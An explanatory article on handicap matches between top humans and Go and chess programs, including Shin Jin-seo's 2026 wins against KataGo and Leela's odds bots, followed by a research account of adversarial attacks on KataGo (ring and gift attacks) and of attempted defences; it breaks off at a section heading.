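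The Yangcheng Evening News observed that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent can be almost sure that the program has an answer ready. In handicap games, strong players therefore play safe, avoiding fights and trying to protect the lead that their extra stones gave them. In an even game they don't have that lead, so a player who keeps giving up a few points to stay safe will lose.

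Nine years of study have made professionals better at Go, but they still cannot compete with the programs on equal terms. Few serious games have been played on those terms recently, so part of the evidence is what players say. In January 2019 Shin, then 18, became the fifth professional to lose to the South Korean program HanDol. He told reporters that his generation would find it hard to win even if they worked hard, and that there had been "a big difference in judgment" (Aju News). He has since become the best player in the world and studied with AI as intensively as anyone, but he still considers games without a handicap too hard. Lee is no more optimistic. In Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go*, from March 2026, he recalls losing to AI after his retirement even with two extra stones. He later won narrowly when the program had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time.

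## Handicap games: how much extra material offsets the machine's skill

Even games between top humans and top programs are now so one-sided that they reveal little about the size of the gap. Organisers can measure it better by raising the human's head start until the human scores 50%. The head start at that point expresses the skill gap in the game's own resources, such as pieces in chess or points of territory in Go. Close contests also yield more information per game. If a program wins 99% of its even games, about three in four 30-game series will contain no human win, and such a result can't distinguish a lead of 800 rating points from one of 1,200. Thirty games that end roughly level determine the players' relative strength at that handicap to within about 125 points either way.

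How much extra material a human needs depends on the time control, the human player, and how well the program plays from behind, which turned out to be a separate skill from playing well in an equal position.

### Why ordinary chess engines give odds badly

In chess, handicap games are called odds games, and the stronger side usually starts without a knight, a rook or the queen. An ordinary engine chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best replies. When it starts a knight down, it therefore evaluates every line as lost and picks the one that loses most slowly against perfect play. That line may well include trades of pieces, which a human with an extra knight wants, because even trades leave the deficit the same size but make it matter more. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs a set of odds-playing programs on home computers, explains this as a ratio in *Hikaru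 completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), where he says that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4.

Kaufman's programs are versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that combines a neural network with search, as KataGo does. The first ones relied on a setting called Contempt. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and Contempt adjusts these estimates as if the opponent were weaker by a chosen number of rating points. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* lists a configuration with Contempt set to 450. With this setting, a tangled position scores better than a simple one that is objectively just as bad, because a weaker opponent is more likely to make mistakes in it. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension.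 He said Leela often had to make its position worse, for example by sacrificing a couple of pawns on top of the missing piece.

The larger improvement came from new training. The developers trained a network further on knight-odds games between the Contempt version of Leela and an engine that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Because training moves a network's estimates towards the actual results, the new network could learn how often the side without the knight wins from a given position against an opponent who makes human mistakes. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, networks trained for specific odds were much stronger than Leela with Contempt alone.

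Leela's odds play is therefore a counter-strategy against human players in general, much as anti-computer chess was a counter-strategy against engines. In an example from an article on Lichess, the free chess site where the bots play, Leela retreats a knight to avoid a trade, even though the retreat makes its position objectively worse. Kaufman thinks the style also works against non-human opponents, since the side with less material should avoid equal trades against anyone. In the project's tests, the odds bots did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. Kaufman expects a smaller advantage against traditional engines.

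### Results against grandmasters

The table lists the main results against Leela, newest first. A clock of 3+2 means the human had three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move. Scores are from the human side, with a draw counting as half a point.

| Date | Human | Handicap | Clock | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | 20–14 |
| November 2025 | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | Rook | 90+30 | 9–22 |
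| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 4½–9½ |
| Before July 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 2–14 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | ½–8½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 4½–3½ |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Slower than 3+2 | 2½–1½ |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 3+2 | 2–8 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 3–15 |
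| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5+3 at first, later 3+2 | 7–3 |

Leela's new training had a large effect. Navara played the Contempt version and won the 3+2 part of the match 4½–1½. Nine months later, Liang, whose rating was almost identical, played the specialised network and lost the 3+2 part 8–2 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). By the Elo formula, the two results differ by roughly 430 points, though 16 games give only a rough estimate. A match against an untuned engine can therefore make the skill gap look much smaller than it is.

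Earlier engines could overcome only much smaller handicaps. In 2007 Rybka gave the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest a pawn in each game and won 5½–2½. A year later, Vadim Milov scored 4–2 against it in games where he had either an extra pawn or a rook for a knight. Nakamura lost 2½–1½ to the engine Komodo in 2016 with handicaps of about the same size. A knight was too much for a later version, Komodo Dragon, which won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 of its knight-odds games in three matches against grandmasters, according to Marcogio9. Leela won 14 of 18 games against Lenderman at the same handicap, although that match was unofficial.

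### How the clock changes the price

These matches also show how much a human gains from extra time. Leela's operators limit its search to a fixed number of positions per move, so in the knight-odds matches it moved almost instantly whatever the time limit, and slower games helped only the human. Liang's match began at ten minutes plus five seconds a move, and under the terms in Kaufman's announcement, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Liang could ask for a new time limit after every two games. Liang won one game and drew three at limits slower than three minutes plus two seconds a move (3+2), but won none of the ten games at 3+2.

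Benjamin, who was rated 2473 and had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue for its 1997 match with Kasparov, then played Leela with an hour a game plus 30 seconds a move. He won the first two games, lost one and drew five. Kaufman said in a forum discussion with Uri Blass (*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025) that the operators had raised Leela's limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move after the first day. Leela outscored Benjamin from then on, although Kaufman allowed that this could be a coincidence. The day after the match, Caruana, then ranked second in the world and rated more than 300 points above Benjamin, played nine games against Leela with three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. He managed only one draw.

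The longest test at a slow time limit took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Nineteen players, up to international master (the title below grandmaster), had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and most started a rook ahead against Leela. They won 5 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 18. Against opponents with an average rating of 2166, Leela performed at 2321, compared with 2909 in blitz games against top-50 grandmasters with the same handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that the longer clock is worth about 600 rating points to a strong human.

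That figure is probably too high. Leela performs better against stronger opponents, partly because when the opening goes badly it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela performed at 2417, which would put the effect of the clock nearer to 500 points. Even those players were far weaker than the grandmasters in the blitz sample.

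An extra second per move can matter too. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to make a plus score over 30 games against a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. At three minutes a game with no added time, or an equivalent limit, the bot scored over 86% against the strongest entrants, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, so the change gave players at least 70 seconds on top of the original 180 in a typical win. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot's performance was over 100 points lower with the added second. Some of that drop may be due to practice, because players had already gained experience at the faster limit before most of the slower games.

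Xiong won the prize with a score of 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. He credited his many earlier one-minute games against the queen-odds bot for the win. Nobody else reached an even score at this time limit, and the runner-up finished at 25–32. So a very strong player can beat the bot with practice, but most of the strong players who tried could not.

Time matters even more when the human has only a minute for the whole game. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Leela scored 81% in 446 such games, starting without its queen, against players rated above 3,000 in one-minute chess on Lichess. Kaufman said that even the best players needed an extra second per move, or two minutes instead of one, to score above 50% at queen odds.

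The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human would need a rating of about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, to score 50% in slow games at knight odds, and about 2400 at rook odds. Both figures are extrapolations. No player rated above 2463 took part in Jerusalem, and the knight-odds estimate relies heavily on Benjamin's eight games and a single win against an international master. The world's best players would quite possibly win a slow match at either handicap, but nobody has organised one.

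Rook odds also help humans less than the rook's standard value suggests. Chess teachers value a knight at 3 pawns and a rook at 5. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) used 3 and 4.6, and after Jerusalem the project lowered the rook's value to about 4 because rooks do little until the board opens up. After losing 14–2 at knight odds, Nakamura expected a rook to make a bigger difference and was surprised to lose again.

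### What the human does with an extra piece

A player with an extra piece can win without playing better chess than the program overall, by trading off the other pieces until the position is simple enough to play accurately. The humans who won in Jerusalem simplified into winning endgames. In most of the games they lost, they overlooked something in complicated positions that players of their level can usually work out with enough time.

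Simplifying the position takes accuracy, because the program resists it on every move. Lichess measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with those of the engine Stockfish. On that scale, nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. The queen-for-knight bot often steered toward closed positions, where humans couldn't see how to make progress without giving material back. Some players failed to win endgames in which they were a whole piece ahead.

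This also explains why time limits matter so much. Each move is another chance to go wrong, and a player with a few seconds per move will make more mistakes than a player with two minutes. A Go player with a head start faces the same problem but can't trade pieces off the board. The nearest equivalent is to settle large areas early, which leaves fewer moves in which to lose the lead.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

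Shin played KataGo three times in Seoul, on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. He took Black and began each game with two stones on the board. Broadcast estimates put his starting lead at 18½ points, and others range from about 17 to 19. He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Efimenko's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organisers intended the stones and extra time to give both sides a roughly equal chance. But most people in Korean Go thought even one win would be a success, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

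KataGo won the first game. It played unexpected moves in the opening, and Shin's estimated chance of winning, 99% at the start, began to fall after move 70. By move 102 KataGo was ahead, and Shin resigned after 245 moves, as IT Home's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) reports. The 99% is a program's estimate that assumes both sides will play the rest of the game about as well as the program would, so a human who needs 150 more good moves has a much lower chance.

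Shin had hoped to win all three games. He said after the second game that losing the first had made him think even one win would be hard. He changed his approach in the second game, steering the lower right corner into the flying knife, a sequence he knew well. It ran until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board. His estimated chance of winning was still 99% when it ended, and KataGo had fewer places left to create complications.

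KataGo attacked repeatedly after that, but Shin kept his lead past move 150. He then attacked a large white group in the centre and cut it off at move 160. This raised his lead from 6 points to 8 but lowered his estimated chance of winning from 99% to 98%, because the position had become more complicated. KataGo counterattacked, and the estimate fell as low as 89%. Shin said afterwards that he had thought for a while he was losing. He found the right sequence in the centre and won by 4½ points after 290 moves and nearly five hours.

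In the deciding game KataGo opened differently, but Shin again avoided fighting and aimed to secure territory, as he had said he would. He attacked at move 80 and built a large area of influence from the top of the board into the centre, which he turned into territory. He then played safe, counting the score repeatedly until the end, and won by 11½ points after 221 moves (Kang, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin told Kim that before move 100 he had already felt sure of winning, because he did not expect the outlines of the territories to change much. He was presumably describing the third game, since he had been so worried in the second.

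The margins give a rough idea of how quickly Shin lost points with each approach. In the second game his lead fell from 18½ points to 4½, a net loss of 14 points over 145 of his own moves, or about a tenth of a point per move. In the third he lost 7 points over 110 moves, about 0.06 per move. In the first he lost the whole lead in about 51 moves, more than a third of a point per move. These rates are imperfect measures of skill, because a program that is behind may take risks that lose it points, and Shin gave up some points on purpose to stay safe. But they show why a calm game suited him. At the third game's rate, an 18½-point lead would last for nearly 300 of his moves, far longer than a game of Go.

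### How far the Go result can be trusted

Three games are too few to estimate precisely Shin's chance of winning with two stones. He won two of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99% for his chance per game. If his true chance were one in four, he would still win at least two of three games about 16% of the time.

Earlier results with the same handicap make Shin's win more impressive. KataGo had won overwhelmingly in earlier two-stone games against professionals, according to the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, cited by Guancha. FineArt beat Ke Jie in a two-stone game in January 2018. Professionals win roughly 10% of FineArt's casual two-stone games. A player with that chance per game would win at least two games out of three about 3% of the time, so Shin probably did better than the average professional does against FineArt. Part of the reason may be the time limit, since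 those casual games are online and Shin had five hours.

Cheon (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. Lee Sedol had already beaten another strong program, HanDol, with the same two-stone handicap in December 2019, after it missed a simple capture. He lost the other two-stone game in their three-game match.

The time limits helped Shin, but they probably didn't weaken KataGo much. The program ran on four powerful graphics cards and could probably search tens of thousands of visits in 20 seconds. Wang and colleagues rated an older network well above the best humans at only 4,096 visits. Shin's own time may have mattered more. Even if KataGo used its full 20 seconds on every move of the second game, Shin averaged about 100 seconds a move. The chess results suggest that he would do much worse with only a few seconds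 a move.

Shin also benefited from playing a frozen program. He could practise at home against public versions of KataGo, and its loss on 19 July did not change how it played two days later. But his approach of settling a corner early, avoiding fights and counting carefully would help a player with a lead against any stronger opponent, so an update that fixed a specific flaw in KataGo would not have stopped him.

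A version of KataGo trained for this kind of match might have beaten Shin at two stones. KataGo is better at handicap games than AlphaGo would have been because it is designed to gain points as well as to win, so it can still rank moves when its chance of winning is close to zero. But as far as is known, nobody had trained the version Shin faced on games against imitations of professionals with a two-stone lead. In chess, that kind of training turned knight odds at 3+2 from a comfortable handicap for a grandmaster into a losing one within a year. If it worked half as well in Go, two stones would probably no longer be enough for Shin.

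Shin told Kim that the handicap had felt like a wall when he agreed to the match, and that his confidence grew as he prepared. His wins support his belief that humans can narrow the gap, but his margins also fit his view that even games remain out of reach. In an even game, White receives points for moving second, so the players start about level. In the third game, his best of the match, Shin still lost a net seven points to KataGo, which would have been a clear defeat without the two stones.

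## The cyclic attack on superhuman Go programs

Shin needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in 2026. More than three years earlier, Pelrine, a much weaker player, had given a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and won. He knew that KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring, and how to get one to form. Another program had found this strategy by playing about a million games against versions of KataGo, and Pelrine learned it from that program's game records.

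### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues set out to beat one KataGo network, the strongest available when they ran their main experiments in 2022. Their adversary could query the frozen network, but otherwise it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary played all its training games against KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

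Wang and colleagues also had to change the adversary's search. A normal Go program uses its own network to predict both sides' moves, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's network would have predicted KataGo's replies poorly, so on KataGo's turns in the search, the adversary drew a move from the probabilities in KataGo's policy network. This method models KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. A more accurate version ran KataGo's whole search at each of its turns, which multiplied the computation by KataGo's visits per move. The main results used the version that required less computation.

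The adversary started with random weights, so it would have lost every game to a strong opponent and learned little. The researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo playing without search, and moved on to a later version each time the adversary won more than half its games. After ten older versions, it faced the target network. They then increased the target's search in steps, from one visit per move to 131,072. From two visits on, they required a 75% win rate before each step.

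Training the adversary took about 2,220 days on a V100, a type of graphics card. KataGo's own training took at least 15,880, so the attack used less than 14% as much compute. Most of the attack's compute went to calculating KataGo's moves at high search settings. The adversary needed less than 2% as many training games as KataGo. A copy that Wang and colleagues saved after using 7.6% of KataGo's training compute already won 94% of its games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits per move.

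### The passing trick and the dispute over scoring

The team's first adversary had used a much less impressive strategy. It took one corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo and scattered a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured them but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and it won on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo.

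The result depends on how the game is scored. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard ruleset for computer Go, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stone borders it. The scattered stones therefore kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counted in full. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them before counting, so KataGo would win easily. One Go player wrote in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022) that the researchers had "just beat the server, or the ruleset or whichever it is".

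Tony Wang, the paper's lead author, answered this objection in the discussion below *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*. KataGo's network receives the ruleset as an input, and its training included rules under which passing loses in these positions. One critic argued that an exception in the training rules excused KataGo, but withdrew the claim after checking the definition and finding that the exception did not apply. KataGo also stops passing in these positions when it searches a little, so its network is misjudging the position, not applying some other rule under which the pass wins. In 247 of 250 games that the team examined, KataGo passed and lost. After its last move, it typically estimated that it led by around 135 points, but it lost by an average of 86.

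The objection still has some force, because hardly anyone uses KataGo with so little search. An early version of Wang, Gleave and colleagues' *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* reported more than 80% wins against KataGo at a near-superhuman setting. When the team later repeated the tests under conditions closer to real matches, the results were much weaker. Even with the more accurate and compute-intensive search, the adversary won 88% of games against KataGo with 8 visits per move and 8% against KataGo with 16. *Pass attack*, published by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, puts the limit of the attack at around 8 visits. The passing trick therefore exposed a flaw in the network on its own, but not in a superhuman program.

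Wang and colleagues blocked the first adversary's attack with a hard-coded rule that KataGo could not pass while it still had a legal move outside its own completely secure territory. The first adversary then lost every game. But the rule hurt KataGo in seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. Passing is often the right move there, and the patched program could not do it. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and this adversary found the cyclic attack.

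### How the ring attack works on the board

Stones of one colour that connect along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. If two opposing groups without two eyes surround each other, the players race to fill the liberties of each other's group, and the slower player loses their stones.

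*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the paper, describes steps that a strong human can follow. The attacker first builds a small group inside the program's area, with barely enough room to live. The program surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then places a loose line of stones around the outside, so that the ring can't connect to the program's other groups. The ring is now trapped between the attacker's inner and outer stones, and the attacker starts filling its liberties. A human would notice the danger and break out or capture some of the attacking stones. The program plays elsewhere, often for small gains, until the ring can't be saved.

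Wang and colleagues analysed one of the adversary's wins against KataGo playing at 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. On move 20 the adversary began to build a small square of stones that looked dead by normal standards. At move 74 it began using those stones to set up an encirclement, and over the next hundred or so moves it surrounded a ring of KataGo's stones in the top left. The game was lost for KataGo after move 189. Until then, it could have saved the ring with a simple move that even someone with a few months' experience might have found.

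KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates are less extreme and change much more slowly.

Partway through its training, the adversary was winning by a cruder method. It trapped large groups that were often not rings, surrounding them with stones that KataGo could have captured on its next move. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. From about the halfway point, the adversary relied mainly on rings. It began to win consistently against KataGo with search only near the end, when it had learned to set traps that took longer to close.

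### How often the adversary won

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these tests.

| Opponent | Opponent's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

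The 72% figure comes from only fifty games, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, about 58% to 84%. But ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for normal play.

More search helps KataGo, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. They then took five positions from games it had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion, and it still chose a losing move in all five. The adversary had also learned to set deeper traps, so that KataGo with ten million visits made its fatal mistake about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with about six for the version with less search. Search relies on the network, so correcting an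 error that the network makes throughout a line can take an enormous number of visits. Chess engines had a similar problem with slow attacks that their evaluation did not detect.

The adversary usually wins or loses by a large margin. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* includes sample games against KataGo with ten million visits, in which the adversary won by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost twice, by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes. In ten losses the team studied, it had always made a ring or come within one stone of making one. In four of them, it missed a chance to capture the ring.

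ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another strong Go program, are more vulnerable than the adversary's low scores against them suggest. The adversary had never trained against either program, and during these games it predicted their moves as if it were playing KataGo. Replying to the blog post, Tony Wang calculated that a player who scored 3.5% against the top-ranked human would be among about the top 250 players in the world.

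The adversary plays like a beginner. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. The team also let the public play it on the Go server KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. It predicted human moves as if they were KataGo's, which may have lost it some games, but the team doubts that a better model of its opponents would have changed much. The adversary also did badly against a very early copy of KataGo, though that copy is far weaker than the finished program. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early copy often escaped the traps by accident, because it made more unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead.

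### Pelrine's wins by hand

Pelrine co-authored the paper and was the team's Go expert. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. He studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer help.

Pelrine's best-known result, 14 wins in 15 games, appears both in the paper and on FAR AI's page. His opponent was JBXKata005, at the time the strongest bot available on KGS. It was a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, though PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* calls it simply KataGo. In the game he lost, Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Based on these 15 games, his true win rate is probably between about 68% and nearly 100%. He then gave the same bot head starts of three, five and nine stones and won each time. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would be almost certain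 to beat any opponent.

He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally can't win. The team gives no win rate for those games. In the KataGo game, he had his inner group in place by move 36, and by move 95 he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

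Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, while the adversary had won 6% of its games against Leela Zero when Leela Zero was searching more. The search settings explain some of the difference, but Pelrine could probably also adapt to Leela Zero's replies, whereas the adversary kept predicting KataGo's.

These results come from Pelrine's team, but other people have since used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the method does not depend on one player or one program.

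People had not found the cyclic attack themselves in three years of playing against KataGo. Someone playing ten games a day would need more than 270 years to play the million games that the adversary program played. David Wu, KataGo's creator, says people noticed around 2020 or 2021 that Go programs misjudge ring-shaped groups. But rings are rare in normal play, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had realised that a player could consistently create them and win. Pelrine got the plan from the adversary program but still needed his own skill to carry it out in positions he had not seen before.

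### Why Go programs misjudge rings

Wu's explanation, in a reply to the blog post, starts with the programs' use of convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network combines information from a point on the board and the points right next to it, so information travels across the board one step per layer. To count a long group's liberties, the network therefore has to pass partial counts from stone to stone. For example, a stone that receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and touches one more liberty itself passes a count of four to the west.

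This way of counting liberties works if the group branches like a tree, because the counts never come back to where they started. In a ring, they can go all the way around, and the network may count the same liberties again. A ring with ten liberties might look as if it had twenty or thirty, far too many for the opponent to fill in time. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so training would give the network little reason to learn the more complicated method.

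The best evidence comes from small changes to the board. KataGo can predict who will own each point at the end of the game, so Wu could see which groups it evaluated as safe. The large error appeared when he completed a ring and disappeared when he broke it, even if the inner group remained surrounded. The blog post had doubted that miscounting fully explained the failures, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, since the failures occur specifically when there is a large ring.

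Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that were almost identical, except that one had a complete ring and the other a broken one. The best moves and the safety of every group were the same in both. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The two positions produced fairly similar numbers up to layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions, and they showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken in both positions.

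These channels clearly respond to rings, but nobody has shown that they count liberties. The later version also began to differ from the original several layers before layer 26, so layer 26 may only reflect an earlier error. In the retraining that began in December 2022, Wu started roughly 0.1% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, according to FAR AI's *Early adversarial training*, and within two months KataGo's predictions in many such positions had changed dramatically. This is consistent with rings having been too rare in training, but also with other explanations of what the network was doing wrong.

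Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right. When RobertJasiek objected in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that it was guesswork about a black box, Wu agreed that it was "not proven". He had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found the same misjudgement in all three. But all three use convolutional networks and learned through self-play, so the comparison can't show which of the two causes the misjudgement.

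### Were these programs ever superhuman?

The blog post argued that a program isn't superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* also said that the flaws cast doubt on the label. Wang and colleagues kept using the label because they meant strength in normal play. They estimated that their target network was stronger than the best human above 128 visits per move. They made this estimate by chaining results between different programs, which assumes that skill is transitive. The estimate is reasonable for opponents who play ordinary Go, but it is little help in predicting results against someone who knows the cyclic attack.

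One commenter thought the post's title gave people too much credit, since the strategy came from a training run that used 7–14% as much compute as KataGo's. The post's author compared it to preparing for a chess game with a computer: if the computer found a refutation of one of Magnus Carlsen's favourite openings, a player who used it would still have beaten Carlsen. The reply was that training an attack on millions of queries to a simulated Carlsen would be a borderline case. But as the author pointed out, nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning moves. A person can learn only something general enough to use in new positions, and such knowledge is a normal part of skill at a game.

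The author is right that Pelrine won, since he chose every move himself and the bot had no handicap. The commenter is also right that humans might not have discovered the plan unaided, as there is no sign that anyone was close to finding it. The commenter who objected that the problem was specific to KataGo withdrew the objection after Tony Wang explained that other top programs had the same weakness.

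The 2022 networks dominated people who did not know about the ring attack, but lost that dominance against strong players who did. A human champion with the same blind spot would probably lose a game or two and then learn to avoid the trap, but a program that is not updated will keep losing to it. KataGo has been updated since, and in 2026 Morse told Lantz that it was "100% superhuman". That fairly describes its normal play, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found new ring attacks that still beat the retrained networks in most games.

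## Attempts to make Go programs resist attack

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), several of the researchers who had found the cyclic attack tested three defences against it, including David Wu's retraining of KataGo on ring positions. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because an opponent whose old attack is blocked can look for another. None of the defences produced a robust program, which they defined as one that avoids game-losing blunders an ordinary player would not make and that no adversary trained with little computing power can reliably beat.

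### Training on hand-made ring positions

In December 2022, Wu began adding positions based on the original adversary's strategy to KataGo's training. He added more as online players found other kinds of ring, and the share of self-play games starting from such positions grew from about 0.1% to a few tenths of a percent. The rest of the training continued as before.

This defense stopped the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo's May 2023 network, even without search, beat that adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, and the December 2023 network did not lose to it. But after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the May network, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. A later adversary beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

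In February 2024 Wu added positions from the new attacks. By May the latest ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and it was still improving when they stopped training it.

Pelrine could still win by hand too. In May 2024 he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits per move, although he needed more than 20 attempts. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games by the same team, he finally succeeded by disguising the last threat with a move that took away one of the ring's liberties but also threatened a large, ordinary capture nearby. In July he copied the larger ring instead and won on his third attempt at 4,096 visits. The researchers estimate that this network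 is already stronger than any human in normal play at 64 visits.

### The gift attack

To encourage a different kind of attack, the team also trained another adversary, starting from a copy of the original saved before it had learned to build rings. This adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

The attack starts with a group of the adversary's stones that is dead because it can make only one eye. KataGo needlessly adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both stones, which are called a gift. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but that would return the board to its position before the gift. The positional superko rule, which prevents endless loops, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position. This gives the adversary time to make a second eye and bring the dead group back to life.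 In one sample game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24, then revived one group with a gift at move 344 and lost the lead with another gift at move 366.

Wu looked at the network's outputs and described the cause in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work. The same shape turns up fairly often in normal games, where a different order of moves makes the gift harmless. KataGo's network receives the superko rule as an input, but its predictions in these positions did not change when Wu changed the rule. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised from the many positions where the rule makes no difference.

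KataGo can detect the gift attack by looking only two or three moves ahead, so search fixes this weakness more easily than it fixes the ring attack. The adversary's win rate fell sharply once KataGo had more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine won with a gift in March 2024, but only against KataGo playing with one visit per move. At 256 and 512 visits he could still build the right shapes, but KataGo did not offer the stones. It offers them only when its search rates the gift highly but doesn't examine the replies closely enough to find the danger. The adversary can probably adjust the rest of the board to create those conditions more precisely than a person can. After Wu's February update, the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network.

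### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's patches came months apart and relied on positions that people had chosen. For the second defence, the researchers automated the process. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the adversary that beat it, and trained the network until its results against that adversary stopped improving. About 18% of its training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. Then they trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and repeated the cycle nine times.

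In every round, the network soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, though it rarely reached 100%. It also remained resistant to earlier adversaries. The training made it slightly weaker in normal play, where the final network was rated about 107 points below the original at 4,096 visits.

Every new adversary still won with rings. The second put a very large group inside the ring. The fourth to sixth claimed territory and let the network invade it, and the invasion cut off the inner group and closed the ring around it. The ninth converged on a tiny diamond of stones. A human who has learned to capture the inner group in time can almost certainly stop all of these attacks, but the network had to learn each variation separately.

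The ninth adversary, trained after the last round of defence, beat the final network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate networks. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but 4% and 5% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds made the program harder to beat when it searched a lot.

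### Replacing the convolutional network

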